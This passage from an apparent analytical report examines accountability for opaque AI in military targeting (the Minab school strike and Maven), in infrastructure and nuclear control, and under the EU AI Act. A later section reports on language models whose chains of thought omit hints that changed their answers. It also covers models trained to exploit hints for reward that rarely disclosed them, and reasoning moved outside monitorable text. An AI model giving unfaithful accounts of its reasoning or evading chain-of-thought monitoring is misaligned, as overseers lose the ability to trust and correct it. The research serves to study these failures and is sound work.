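A different rationale might have saved the school. If the screen had shown that the newest image was seven years old and that nobody had compared it with a current one, the officer would have had a reason to request a new image. Ordinary database software could display this. But many targets may have old data. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. If a warning appears beside most targets, officers will soon ignore it, as hospital staff ignore alerts that are usually false. The military would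 have to reserve the strongest warnings for cases such as buildings close to homes or with their own entrance to a public street.

The officers who expected Maven to flag old intelligence needed to know which checks it performed, not how its models worked. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If every officer had known this before the war, none could reasonably have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. The FDA worries about clinicians making the same error.

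If Maven ranked the targets, its opacity could still make it hard for investigators to learn why the school ranked high enough to be struck on the first day, when reviewers had the least time. A language model's explanation of its ranking might not answer this, since the stated reasons may differ from what produced the output.

### The duty to verify and the Pentagon's own rules

The law of war requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The rule appears in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a planner with months to prepare must do more to verify a target than a pilot under fire. Officers are judged by the information reasonably available to them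 at the time, rather than by what emerged later.

On the known facts, verification at Minab seems to have been feasible. The target was a fixed building that had been a school for about a decade, and an internet search could have revealed this. Amnesty International regards the attack as a failure to take feasible precautions and therefore a serious breach of the law. Using AI doesn't change this duty, and a tool that saves time may make more verification feasible.

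The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what levels are appropriate. It covers weapons, so it does not clearly apply to software that helps people compile a target list. People approved the strikes in Iran, and even an approval that took a few seconds might count as human judgment under the directive.

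The other policy, a set of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, addresses the problem more directly. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Both policies are internal rules that a defence secretary can change without asking Congress, and neither gives victims a right to sue.

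An earlier strike suggests that the military does not reliably follow the traceability principle. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that machine learning had helped identify the more than 85 targets hit that night. Two years later, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI played any part in the strike that killed al-Rawi, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was one of the 85.

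In 2026 the military could not determine from its records whether AI had contributed to a particular death, let alone how. This failure is much more basic than the missing software fingerprints in Azarang's survey, and it is avoidable. The agency that runs Maven's computer vision already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The military could keep a similar label attached to each target until after the strike.

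### Questions that records could answer

More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how far the military was using AI in Iran and whether it would investigate the school strike as a possible war crime. Lawyers will also want to know what the planners did to verify the target. Most of these questions concern people and data, and ordinary records could answer them if the military kept them:

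| Question | Record that would help | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the school on a target list? | The database entry and its history of changes | The entry still listed it as military |
| Did anyone know it was a school? | Analysts' notes in every intelligence system | One analyst recorded it in 2019 |
| Did anyone order target vetting? | Requests and approvals | Not disclosed |
| Did AI propose or rank the target? | Maven's logs, with AI suggestions labelled | Accounts conflict |
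| What did the approving officers see, and for how long? | Saved screens and times of approval | Not disclosed |
| Who decided to cut the civilian-harm staff? | Orders and budgets | Hegseth ordered the cuts |
| Should the commander have known better? | All of the above, but it takes a judgement | The UN mission found recklessness |

Only the question about AI might require anyone to look inside a model. The more important part of that question is whether Maven suggested the school, and a log would show that. If Maven did not suggest it, why its models rank targets as they do matters much less to this case. If it did, investigators could rerun the saved version with a corrected entry and see whether the school dropped off the list.

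The obstacle in this case is therefore mostly institutional. An explainable model would not help a committee that cannot see the report. In Bovens's terms, Congress is the forum and the Pentagon is the actor, but the Pentagon has not given its account. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, has also said Congress has not received enough information.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

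The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know what it would do and had some control over it. But a machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

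Militaries usually reply that command responsibility already fills the gap. Commanders decide whether to strike, and they answer for that decision whatever tools they used. They can also be criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. This reply works well for Minab because the failure was predictable. Auditors had criticised the database, officials knew the no-strike list was out of date, and senior leaders had cut the staff who might have noticed the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

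It would work less well if a machine-learning system had picked the school from patterns nobody could follow, and if the system had a strong record of being right. Even then, Kroll's argument from the first section applies, since somebody decided that the system was fit to choose targets and can be asked why. The commander would answer for accepting a known error rate rather than for failing to predict this particular mistake. That seems fair, provided somebody measured the rate.

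Criminal command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and an honest mistake usually isn't one. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the United States called it a "tragic incident". The second was the 2021 Kabul strike, which the United States called a "tragic mistake" and for which the Pentagon disciplined nobody. A doctrine that assigns responsibility does little if no consequences follow, and this was true before AI had much to do with targeting.

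Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described the opposite danger in 2019. She argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its designers.

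At Minab, the analysts and reviewers are at risk of taking all the blame. They missed the school, as the officials said in March, but they were working with a database that did not receive the 2019 note, at a pace somebody else had set. Blaming them alone would be like blaming the water utility's controller for a job the managers had designed badly. Blaming AI alone also draws attention away from the leaders who cut the staff and ordered the assault.

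Approval can also become so quick that the human does little except take the blame. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars reported spending 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a system that at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. The source said they added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

### The military case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want faster targeting. A mobile missile launcher may stay in place for only minutes, and destroying it before it fires can save soldiers and civilians. Hitting many targets at once also gives the enemy less time to hide weapons or retaliate. The former head of the agency that runs Maven's computer vision has said that a 20-person team using the system outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Maven can support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour,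 or one every 3.6 seconds.

These figures measure output and don't show how many of the decisions were right. Hudson, in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500, almost all of them with Maven's support. If one target in a thousand were wrongly identified, a campaign with 1,000 targets would produce one such error on average, and one with 13,500 would produce about 13. A force that works faster and strikes more targets therefore needs a lower error rate to avoid making more mistakes.

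Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can be safer overall even though some of their crashes are horrific. The same could prove true of AI targeting, but the cars' makers and regulators can count crashes and miles. Nobody has published comparable figures for Maven's strikes, and the military may not find out who died in an attack in a closed country. Without such figures, the claim that AI will save civilians may be plausible but is unproven.

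The case for speed is also weaker for a building than for a missile launcher. Commanders may want to hit 1,000 fixed targets on the same morning, but their staff can verify them over the previous months. Even in the last 48 hours, ten people working 12-hour shifts would have 240 hours in total, or about 14 minutes per target. That is long enough to look at a new satellite image and search for the address. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person, who would have less than a minute and a half per target.

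### What has changed since the strike

Most of the known changes involve more AI. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looking for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some targeting experts want targets automatically checked against public services such as Google Maps, and any mismatch sent to a person. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on agentic AI, which The Decoder sees as a move in the same direction.

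In March, while its investigation was under way, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Other countries are buying Maven too. Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026).

An automatic check could well have found the school, which was visible in satellite images and listed online. Such a check would be a sensible use of an opaque model, because a person can confirm a warning on a map without knowing how the model produced it. The greater danger is that the model fails to give a warning. Officers who wrongly assumed that Maven checked for old data will now have more reason to assume it, and may look less carefully themselves. Before relying on the new function, a military should test it on a list that includes hundreds of known schools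 and clinics mislabelled as military sites, and tell every officer who approves targets how many it missed.

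## Power, water and nuclear control rooms

Operators of power stations and waterworks can let an opaque system make decisions and use simple equipment to block the dangerous ones. Targeting staff cannot do this, because no simple device could have recognised the school in Minab. A float switch, however, can detect that a reservoir is running low, so engineers can explain why the AI could not have emptied it, even if they never learn why the AI gave a particular output. Nuclear regulators favour this approach, partly because serious accidents in their industry are too rare for a track record to show whether an AI system is safe.

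### What AI does in a plant

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment operational technology, to distinguish them from the information technology in the offices. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US, Australia, Germany and the UK, published joint guidance on using AI there. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the American cybersecurity agency among them, sorts established and potential uses by how close they are to the machinery:

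| Part of the plant | What AI does or could do |
|---|---|
| Controllers of single machines | Detect anomalies, balance loads, hold a known safe state |
| Screens from which operators run one process | Spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| Systems that supervise the whole site | Predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| Business networks | Improve workflows and look for cyberattacks |

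The AI systems closest to the machinery are mostly predictive models trained on sensor readings, while large language models are used mostly in offices. Suppliers increasingly build AI into their equipment, such as models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency, so a utility may acquire AI without intending to.

There is little public evidence of how well all this works. CISA's one detailed example is a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its figures of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs are targets, not results. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC), says the industry has limited experience with AI in safety and security applications, and its main example is also hypothetical. Use has probably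 grown since. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid. None of these documents includes anything like the Hurricane Center's published errors.

In one of the two invented examples, the only risk the generator company lists is that it might replace equipment too early. In the other, the nuclear regulators describe the opposite mistake. An AI system analyses a turbine's maintenance data to find jobs the plant can skip. If it cuts too many, the turbine will shut down unexpectedly more often, and the reactor will shut down after it. Each reactor shutdown puts demand on safety systems that a plant should use as rarely as possible. This risk is easy to overlook because the turbine is not a safety system, no single recommendation looks dangerous, and a manager who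 counted only the money saved would consider the tool a success.

### Why opacity is harder to manage here

CNSC, ONR and NRC classify AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person. If a system only advises on the maintenance of safety equipment, staff can check its advice before acting on it. If it helps to control or protect a reactor directly, staff may be able to check its outputs in principle, but not in time. Even a faithful rationale would be useless at that moment because nobody could read it before the system acted, whereas the water utility's controller had ten minutes.

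Failures can also spread. When a power station disconnects from the grid, others have to carry its load, and they may disconnect in turn. Several plants may also run the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the model is opaque, operators at the first plant to have trouble cannot easily tell the other plants what to look for. CISA lists longer recovery times among the likely effects of AI that nobody can explain.

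The third difficulty is that serious accidents are rare, as they are with aircraft. By the 3/n rule, a hundred identical plants would have to run for about 300 years without a serious accident to show that an AI control system causes fewer than one per 10,000 years of plant operation.

The nuclear regulators write that there is no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. This assessment is too pessimistic for a small, unchanging network with few inputs, since the ACAS Xu proofs covered every input in a range. It seems fair for a large model that takes in readings from a whole plant.

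Opacity would also change the operators' work. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their instruments, and they check odd readings against another instrument. They trust the control panel because it is predictable. With a black box, they might second-guess good advice or, through automation bias, stop being an effective backup. The regulators suggest displays that show how uncertain the AI is and alarms for questionable performance, neither of which requires the system to explain its outputs.

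### What the joint guidance recommends

CISA encourages operators to use interpretable models where they can, but considers it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. Much of its advice is about how to manage without these tools.

Operators should know how many of a system's alarms are false, and learn to check its outputs against other evidence, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They should keep practising manual operation, because people lose skills they do not use. The plant should log the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity not shared with any person or other machine.

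The guidance also favors designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back, so an attacker who takes over the AI does not gain a route to the machinery. Under the guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For any process that AI runs, operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

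Suppliers should disclose what AI their products contain, tell customers if they discover that it can give improper advice, and let operators switch it off. These steps are voluntary, and a small water company may have as little power over its suppliers as a small bank has over the company that sells it credit scores.

CISA wants a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, but it also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person can't approve a decision that takes a fraction of a second, but can decide beforehand which actions the AI may take. Nuclear regulators have thought hardest about how to enforce those limits.

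### How nuclear regulators would contain AI

Nuclear engineers try to use the simplest technology that will do a job, because they can work out how it might fail. An AI system breaks this rule, so CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest surrounding it with simpler, conventional systems that limit its inputs and outputs. If every output these systems let through is safe, the plant's safety depends on the overall design rather than on the AI. The regulators also want several independent layers of protection, so that no single layer has to work perfectly.

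The regulators do not think this is always possible. An operator would struggle to justify using AI where the consequences would be very severe and no conventional system could prevent them. In other uses the risk is easy to accept. For example, a robot might handle radioactive material inside a sealed glove box so that workers receive a lower dose. The regulators think the chance of the AI damaging the box may be negligible compared with this benefit.

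The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance. It does not anticipate AI standards for the nuclear industry in the near future, so it advises companies to start from existing ones. A company that wanted AI advice in a control room would review the standards for control rooms and safety software, find the gaps, and fill them with other safeguards. The American regulator, the NRC, held a workshop that month on how its existing rules apply to AI, partly to prepare for reviews of future applications, according to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

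### A bound for the pumping station

The regulators state the principle of a bound without working one out. Suppose the water utility from the first section now lets its network stop the pumps without asking the controller. The utility wants at least 100 cubic metres of water in the hospital's reservoir at all times. Customers use up to 100 cubic metres an hour. A backup pump can meet that demand, but it takes up to 90 minutes to get going. The utility installs a float switch that starts the backup pump when the water drops to a set level, and the switch may respond up to 20 cubic metres late. The level must therefore be at least:

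100 + (100 × 1.5) + 20 = 270 cubic metres

If the network wrongly stops the main pumps at the worst moment, just before peak demand, the switch responds while at least 250 cubic metres remain. Customers use 150 while the backup pump starts, which leaves at least 100. This holds whatever caused the mistake, whether a disconnected gauge, a shortcut learned from the extra sensors or an attacker who has taken over the network. It works only if the switch is independent, so the switch uses none of the network's sensors or software, and the network cannot control the backup pump.

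The switch can fail too. Suppose it fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. In the trial, the network raised 60 false alarms in two years, or 30 a year. If each one drained the reservoir down to the switch, the hospital's reserve would be at risk 30 × 1/1,000 = 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. But if a bad update made the network stop the pumps every day, the reserve would be at risk 0.365 times a year, or about once in 2.7 years.

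The network's quality therefore still matters, even with the bound. The more often the network depends on the switch, the more often the switch will fail when it is needed, the same concern as with the reactor's safety systems in the turbine example. To limit this risk, the utility can add a timer that locks the network out for 30 days each time the switch acts. The network could then trigger the switch only about 12 times a year, and as long as the timer works, the reserve would be at risk about once in 80 years even with the bad update.

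The bound protects the hospital, but the float switch does nothing for the pumps if the network misses a real fault. The utility would also need something like a vibration switch that stops any pump that shakes too hard. The controller still doesn't know whether a particular shutdown was right.

The utility gains a rationale it can defend. An engineer can explain why the switch is set at 270 cubic metres, and an inquiry can dispute each number, even though nobody can explain why the network stopped the pumps at 02:40.

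### The safety case

The utility would put this argument into a safety case, the kind of document that NHS standards require for health software. A short version might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Customers never use more than 100 cubic metres an hour | Years of flow records, including fires and burst pipes |
| The backup pump runs within 90 minutes | Timed drills, some of them at night |
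| The switch fails at most once in 1,000 uses | The maker's failure records and the utility's own tests |
| The network cannot reach the switch, timer or backup pump | Wiring diagrams and an attempt to break in |
| Staff can run the station without the network | Regular shifts with the network switched off |

The utility can realistically get this evidence, none of which concerns the network's weights. Showing that a switch fails at most once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. A simple part installed in many plants could plausibly have that record, but a neural network trained for one utility has no such history.

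Any row could still be wrong, so someone independent has to try to refute it. For example, the flow records might not include a large fire. The method also suits some hazards better than others. In the turbine example, the harm builds up over months of skipped maintenance, so no single recommendation exceeds a limit that a switch could enforce. The plant would instead have to count unplanned shutdowns and return to the old schedule if they rose above a set number. On a power grid, it can be hard to find any safe action, since disconnecting a generator protects the generator but may make a shortage worse.

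The table's last row may stop being true before the others do. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. If the utility stops employing night controllers, it will have no one to carry out its manual fallback at night. The researchers compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

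Their resilience agenda, addressed to federal and state governments as well as companies, applies to AI the established ways of reducing the risks of new technology. They want these measures in place now, before fixing problems or changing course becomes too expensive. The timing argument is convincing for equipment that lasts for decades, because fitting a float switch along with the network is much easier than restoring manual controls once they and the people who used them are gone.

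### What a bound costs

One objection to a bound is that it gives up much of the benefit of using AI. If the pumping station's customers normally use only 40 cubic metres an hour at night, the switch could be set at 100 + (40 × 1.5) + 20 = 180 cubic metres. The fixed bound therefore stops the network from using another 90 cubic metres every night, for no apparent reason. But if a fire raised demand to 100 cubic metres an hour at 3 a.m., the lower setting could leave only 10 cubic metres by the time the backup pump started. A network that forecast demand well could safely use more of the water on most nights, but the hospital's reserve would then depend on that forecast, which the bound was meant to prevent.

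How much of an AI's benefit a bound removes depends on where that benefit comes from. Early warnings of faults, or pumping when electricity is cheap, work almost as well inside the bound as outside it. But the benefit of running a grid or a reservoir closer to its physical limits comes from operating where the bound forbids the AI to go. An operator could loosen the bound gradually as evidence builds up, but evidence about rare events, such as a fire at 3 a.m., builds up slowly. The nuclear regulators leave open the possibility that better methods will eventually verify AI for such uses. For now, it makes sense to give up this benefit where a failure could cut off a hospital, though a strict bound would be excessive where the worst outcome is a wasted visit by a repair crew.

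### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers infrastructure through its list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 2 of the list includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Besides the automatic logging in Article 12, the main duties are these:

- Under Article 13, the supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and help users interpret its output.
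- Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it.
- Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

A stop button is of little use when a process moves too fast for an operator to press it in time. Article 15 suits fast processes better because it allows suppliers to make a system robust through backup or fail-safe plans, which could include a float switch.

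These duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and older guides may still give that date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms both new dates and reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

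If a supplier put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private utility could buy an existing model in 2028 and run it for decades without these duties. The rule gives suppliers a reason to leave an old design unchanged even when a change would make it safer.

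The European Union also redefined "safety component". The term now excludes AI that only improves performance or efficiency in ways unrelated to safety, but covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The turbine tool could be hard to classify because its supplier would call it an efficiency tool, yet its mistakes would lead to more reactor shutdowns. The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for such classifications until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

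Under Article 86, people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system have the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The amendment did not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower, for example, could use it before then.

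Article 86 does not cover infrastructure, because it excludes everything under point 2 of Annex III. If the hospital lost its water, its patients could not use the article to demand an explanation from the utility. The exception is understandable, since the network made no decision about any particular patient, and a list of the sensor readings behind the shutdown would not help the patients much. They would want to know why the reservoir had no working protection. A regulator or a court could demand the logs and the safety case to find out, but the patients would have to rely on one of them to do so.

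## Language models whose stated reasons may not be the real ones

The water utility's network produces a recommendation without an explanation. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, would also write a paragraph explaining why the pumps should stop, and an institution could easily file that paragraph as the reason for its decision. Whether such explanations are accurate already matters in practice, because the US military runs Claude inside Maven and American bank supervisors have left generative AI out of their guidance on models. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the explanations are often incomplete and sometimes wrong about what produced the output.

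### Reasoning written out as text

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass from input to output. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this text to a scratchpad. Researchers call the text a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones before answering.

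A chain of thought is more likely than a LIME or SHAP explanation to reflect a model's real reasoning, because the model uses the text to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, cites evidence that language models can do complex multi-step reasoning only when they write it out. But much of the computation happens within each pass through the network and never appears in the text. A model may not need written steps to answer an easy question, so any steps it does write could have little to do with how it reached the answer.

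### Planting a hint

Researchers have no list of the true causes of a model's answer to compare with its stated reasons, so they introduce a known cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

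Anthropic's researchers ran this test in 2025 on their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on other models with the same six types of hint:

- an expert's opinion, such as a Stanford professor's, that a certain answer is right;
- a claim that the model chose that answer in an earlier conversation;
- a visual pattern, such as always putting the hinted answer first;
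- a tag in the question's metadata that appears to contain the answer key;
- a description of the answer that an automatic grader will accept;
- a statement that the answer comes from unauthorised access to the key.

In Anthropic's test, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete. Anthropic also tested models that had learned during training to exploit such hints for a higher score, and these mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

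An expert's opinion is the most worrying kind of hint for a hospital. Suppose a doctor types "I suspect pneumonia" and asks a model for a diagnosis. The model agrees and lists three findings from the patient's record. The record now appears to contain a second opinion based on those findings, but the model may only have repeated the doctor's suspicion, just as Epic's first sepsis score seems to have repeated doctors' suspicions.

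### Newer models

Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The five text-based hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young classified each case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", and three other models judged the cases where it found none.

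| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the expert's opinion. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then appear to reach the same answer independently. The phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but someone investigating a bad decision would want to know whether the model had relied on the professor's opinion.

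With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, different judging and possible updates to the model, so these figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Some answers may have changed by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint.

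An organisation that saves only a model's final answers will lose most of the disclosures. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation is that they have learned to give short answers and leave out the working.

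Many language models now work as agents that fetch documents and operate software. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 models in a setting closer to this kind of work. The models gave opinions on questions such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers planted signs of the user's own preferences, either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as emails or browsing history. They then measured how often an answer followed the preference while the chain of thought recorded no decision to do so:

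Unrecorded rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, the unrecorded rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. On every model, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool. This is a problem for accountability because agents get much of their information through tools.

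Gema and colleagues tried to remedy this by telling models to name the source of everything they used. The gap in disclosure between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models but widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about the user's message, rather than more about the tools.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted an invented reason into a model's own chain of thought, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models' later explanations did not acknowledge it. A chain of thought can therefore influence an answer even when the model's explanation leaves it out.

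### Tracing the computation

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model computes without relying on what it writes. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. The activity of a single unit in a language model is hard to interpret because the unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. They built it from "features" that more often correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then drew a graph for one prompt at a time, showing which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. To test the graph, they suppressed or strengthened features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they expected.

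Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Claude probably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and learned to do addition separately.

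Claude's explanation is a valid justification for the answer 95, and anyone can check it, but it doesn't describe how Claude reached that answer. This hardly matters for addition, where the answer is right or wrong whatever the method, but it would matter if a loan were refused, because a plausible justification could hide the real reason.

Circuit tracing is far from ready for routine audits. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, a graph captured only part of the computation and omitted how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and an agent's transcript can run to many thousands. At three hours each, 1,000 decisions would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

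Laboratories have begun to use simpler interpretability methods before releasing a model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its published safety assessment included such tests for the first time. Researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test to see whether the model's good behaviour depended on them. These tests were one part of a long assessment. No auditor or operator is publicly known to have approved a deployment based on a circuit trace.

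### Whether the text is still worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* presents a model's written reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety, because a person or a second program can read it for signs of trouble. This can work even if the reasoning is incomplete, as long as a model attempting something difficult and harmful has to write down some of its plan. Young warns, however, that monitoring gives "a false sense of security" if models leave out what influenced them.

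These positions can be reconciled because a chain of thought that mentions an improper influence gives an investigator a good lead, while one that mentions none provides much less information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain email influenced a recommendation, and that the model mentions such influences 70% of the time and never invents one. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the email, the chance that it influenced the recommendation falls to 23%. If the model mentions influences only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the chance falls only to 43%. A monitor that catches some of the bad cases is still useful, but someone who has to answer for a particular case can't rule out an influence because the text doesn't mention it.

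Gema and colleagues also measured how much the chain of thought helps a monitor. They asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. With access to the conversation, the answer and the chain of thought, it had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. The chain of thought added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when it came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more. This is a hard test for the optimists about monitoring, though, because a model can slant an opinion without any written working, and their argument is about long, difficult tasks.

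OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. The paper calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases and says the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought for it. As indirect measures of monitorability, the researchers studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training on other models' output could increase the second.

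One such change may already have happened. In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new design that lets it do more of its reasoning outside the text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the chief scientist had also co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind.

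An institution should therefore keep the chain of thought if it can get it, and check it as investigators would check a witness statement. But AI companies often withhold the raw text, and even specialist evaluators have had to negotiate for access. A hospital or utility that buys a model may have only the final answer, which is where Young found the fewest acknowledgements.

### What organisations can record instead

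Suppose the water utility uses a language-model agent to plan maintenance. The agent recommends postponing a bearing replacement for six weeks because vibration is within limits. An engineer approves this after 40 seconds, and the bearing fails in the fourth week. If the utility kept good records, investigators could establish a lot without trusting the agent's explanation:

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
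|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | What the utility asked for | How the model weighed each instruction |
| Copies of the documents retrieved | A manager's email about cutting overtime was among them | Whether the email affected the recommendation |
| Tool calls and their results | The agent never opened the latest inspection report | Why it didn't |
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the recommendation | That a second run will give the same result |
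| Human approval, with the time and the screen shown | Who approved it, and how quickly | How carefully the engineer considered it |

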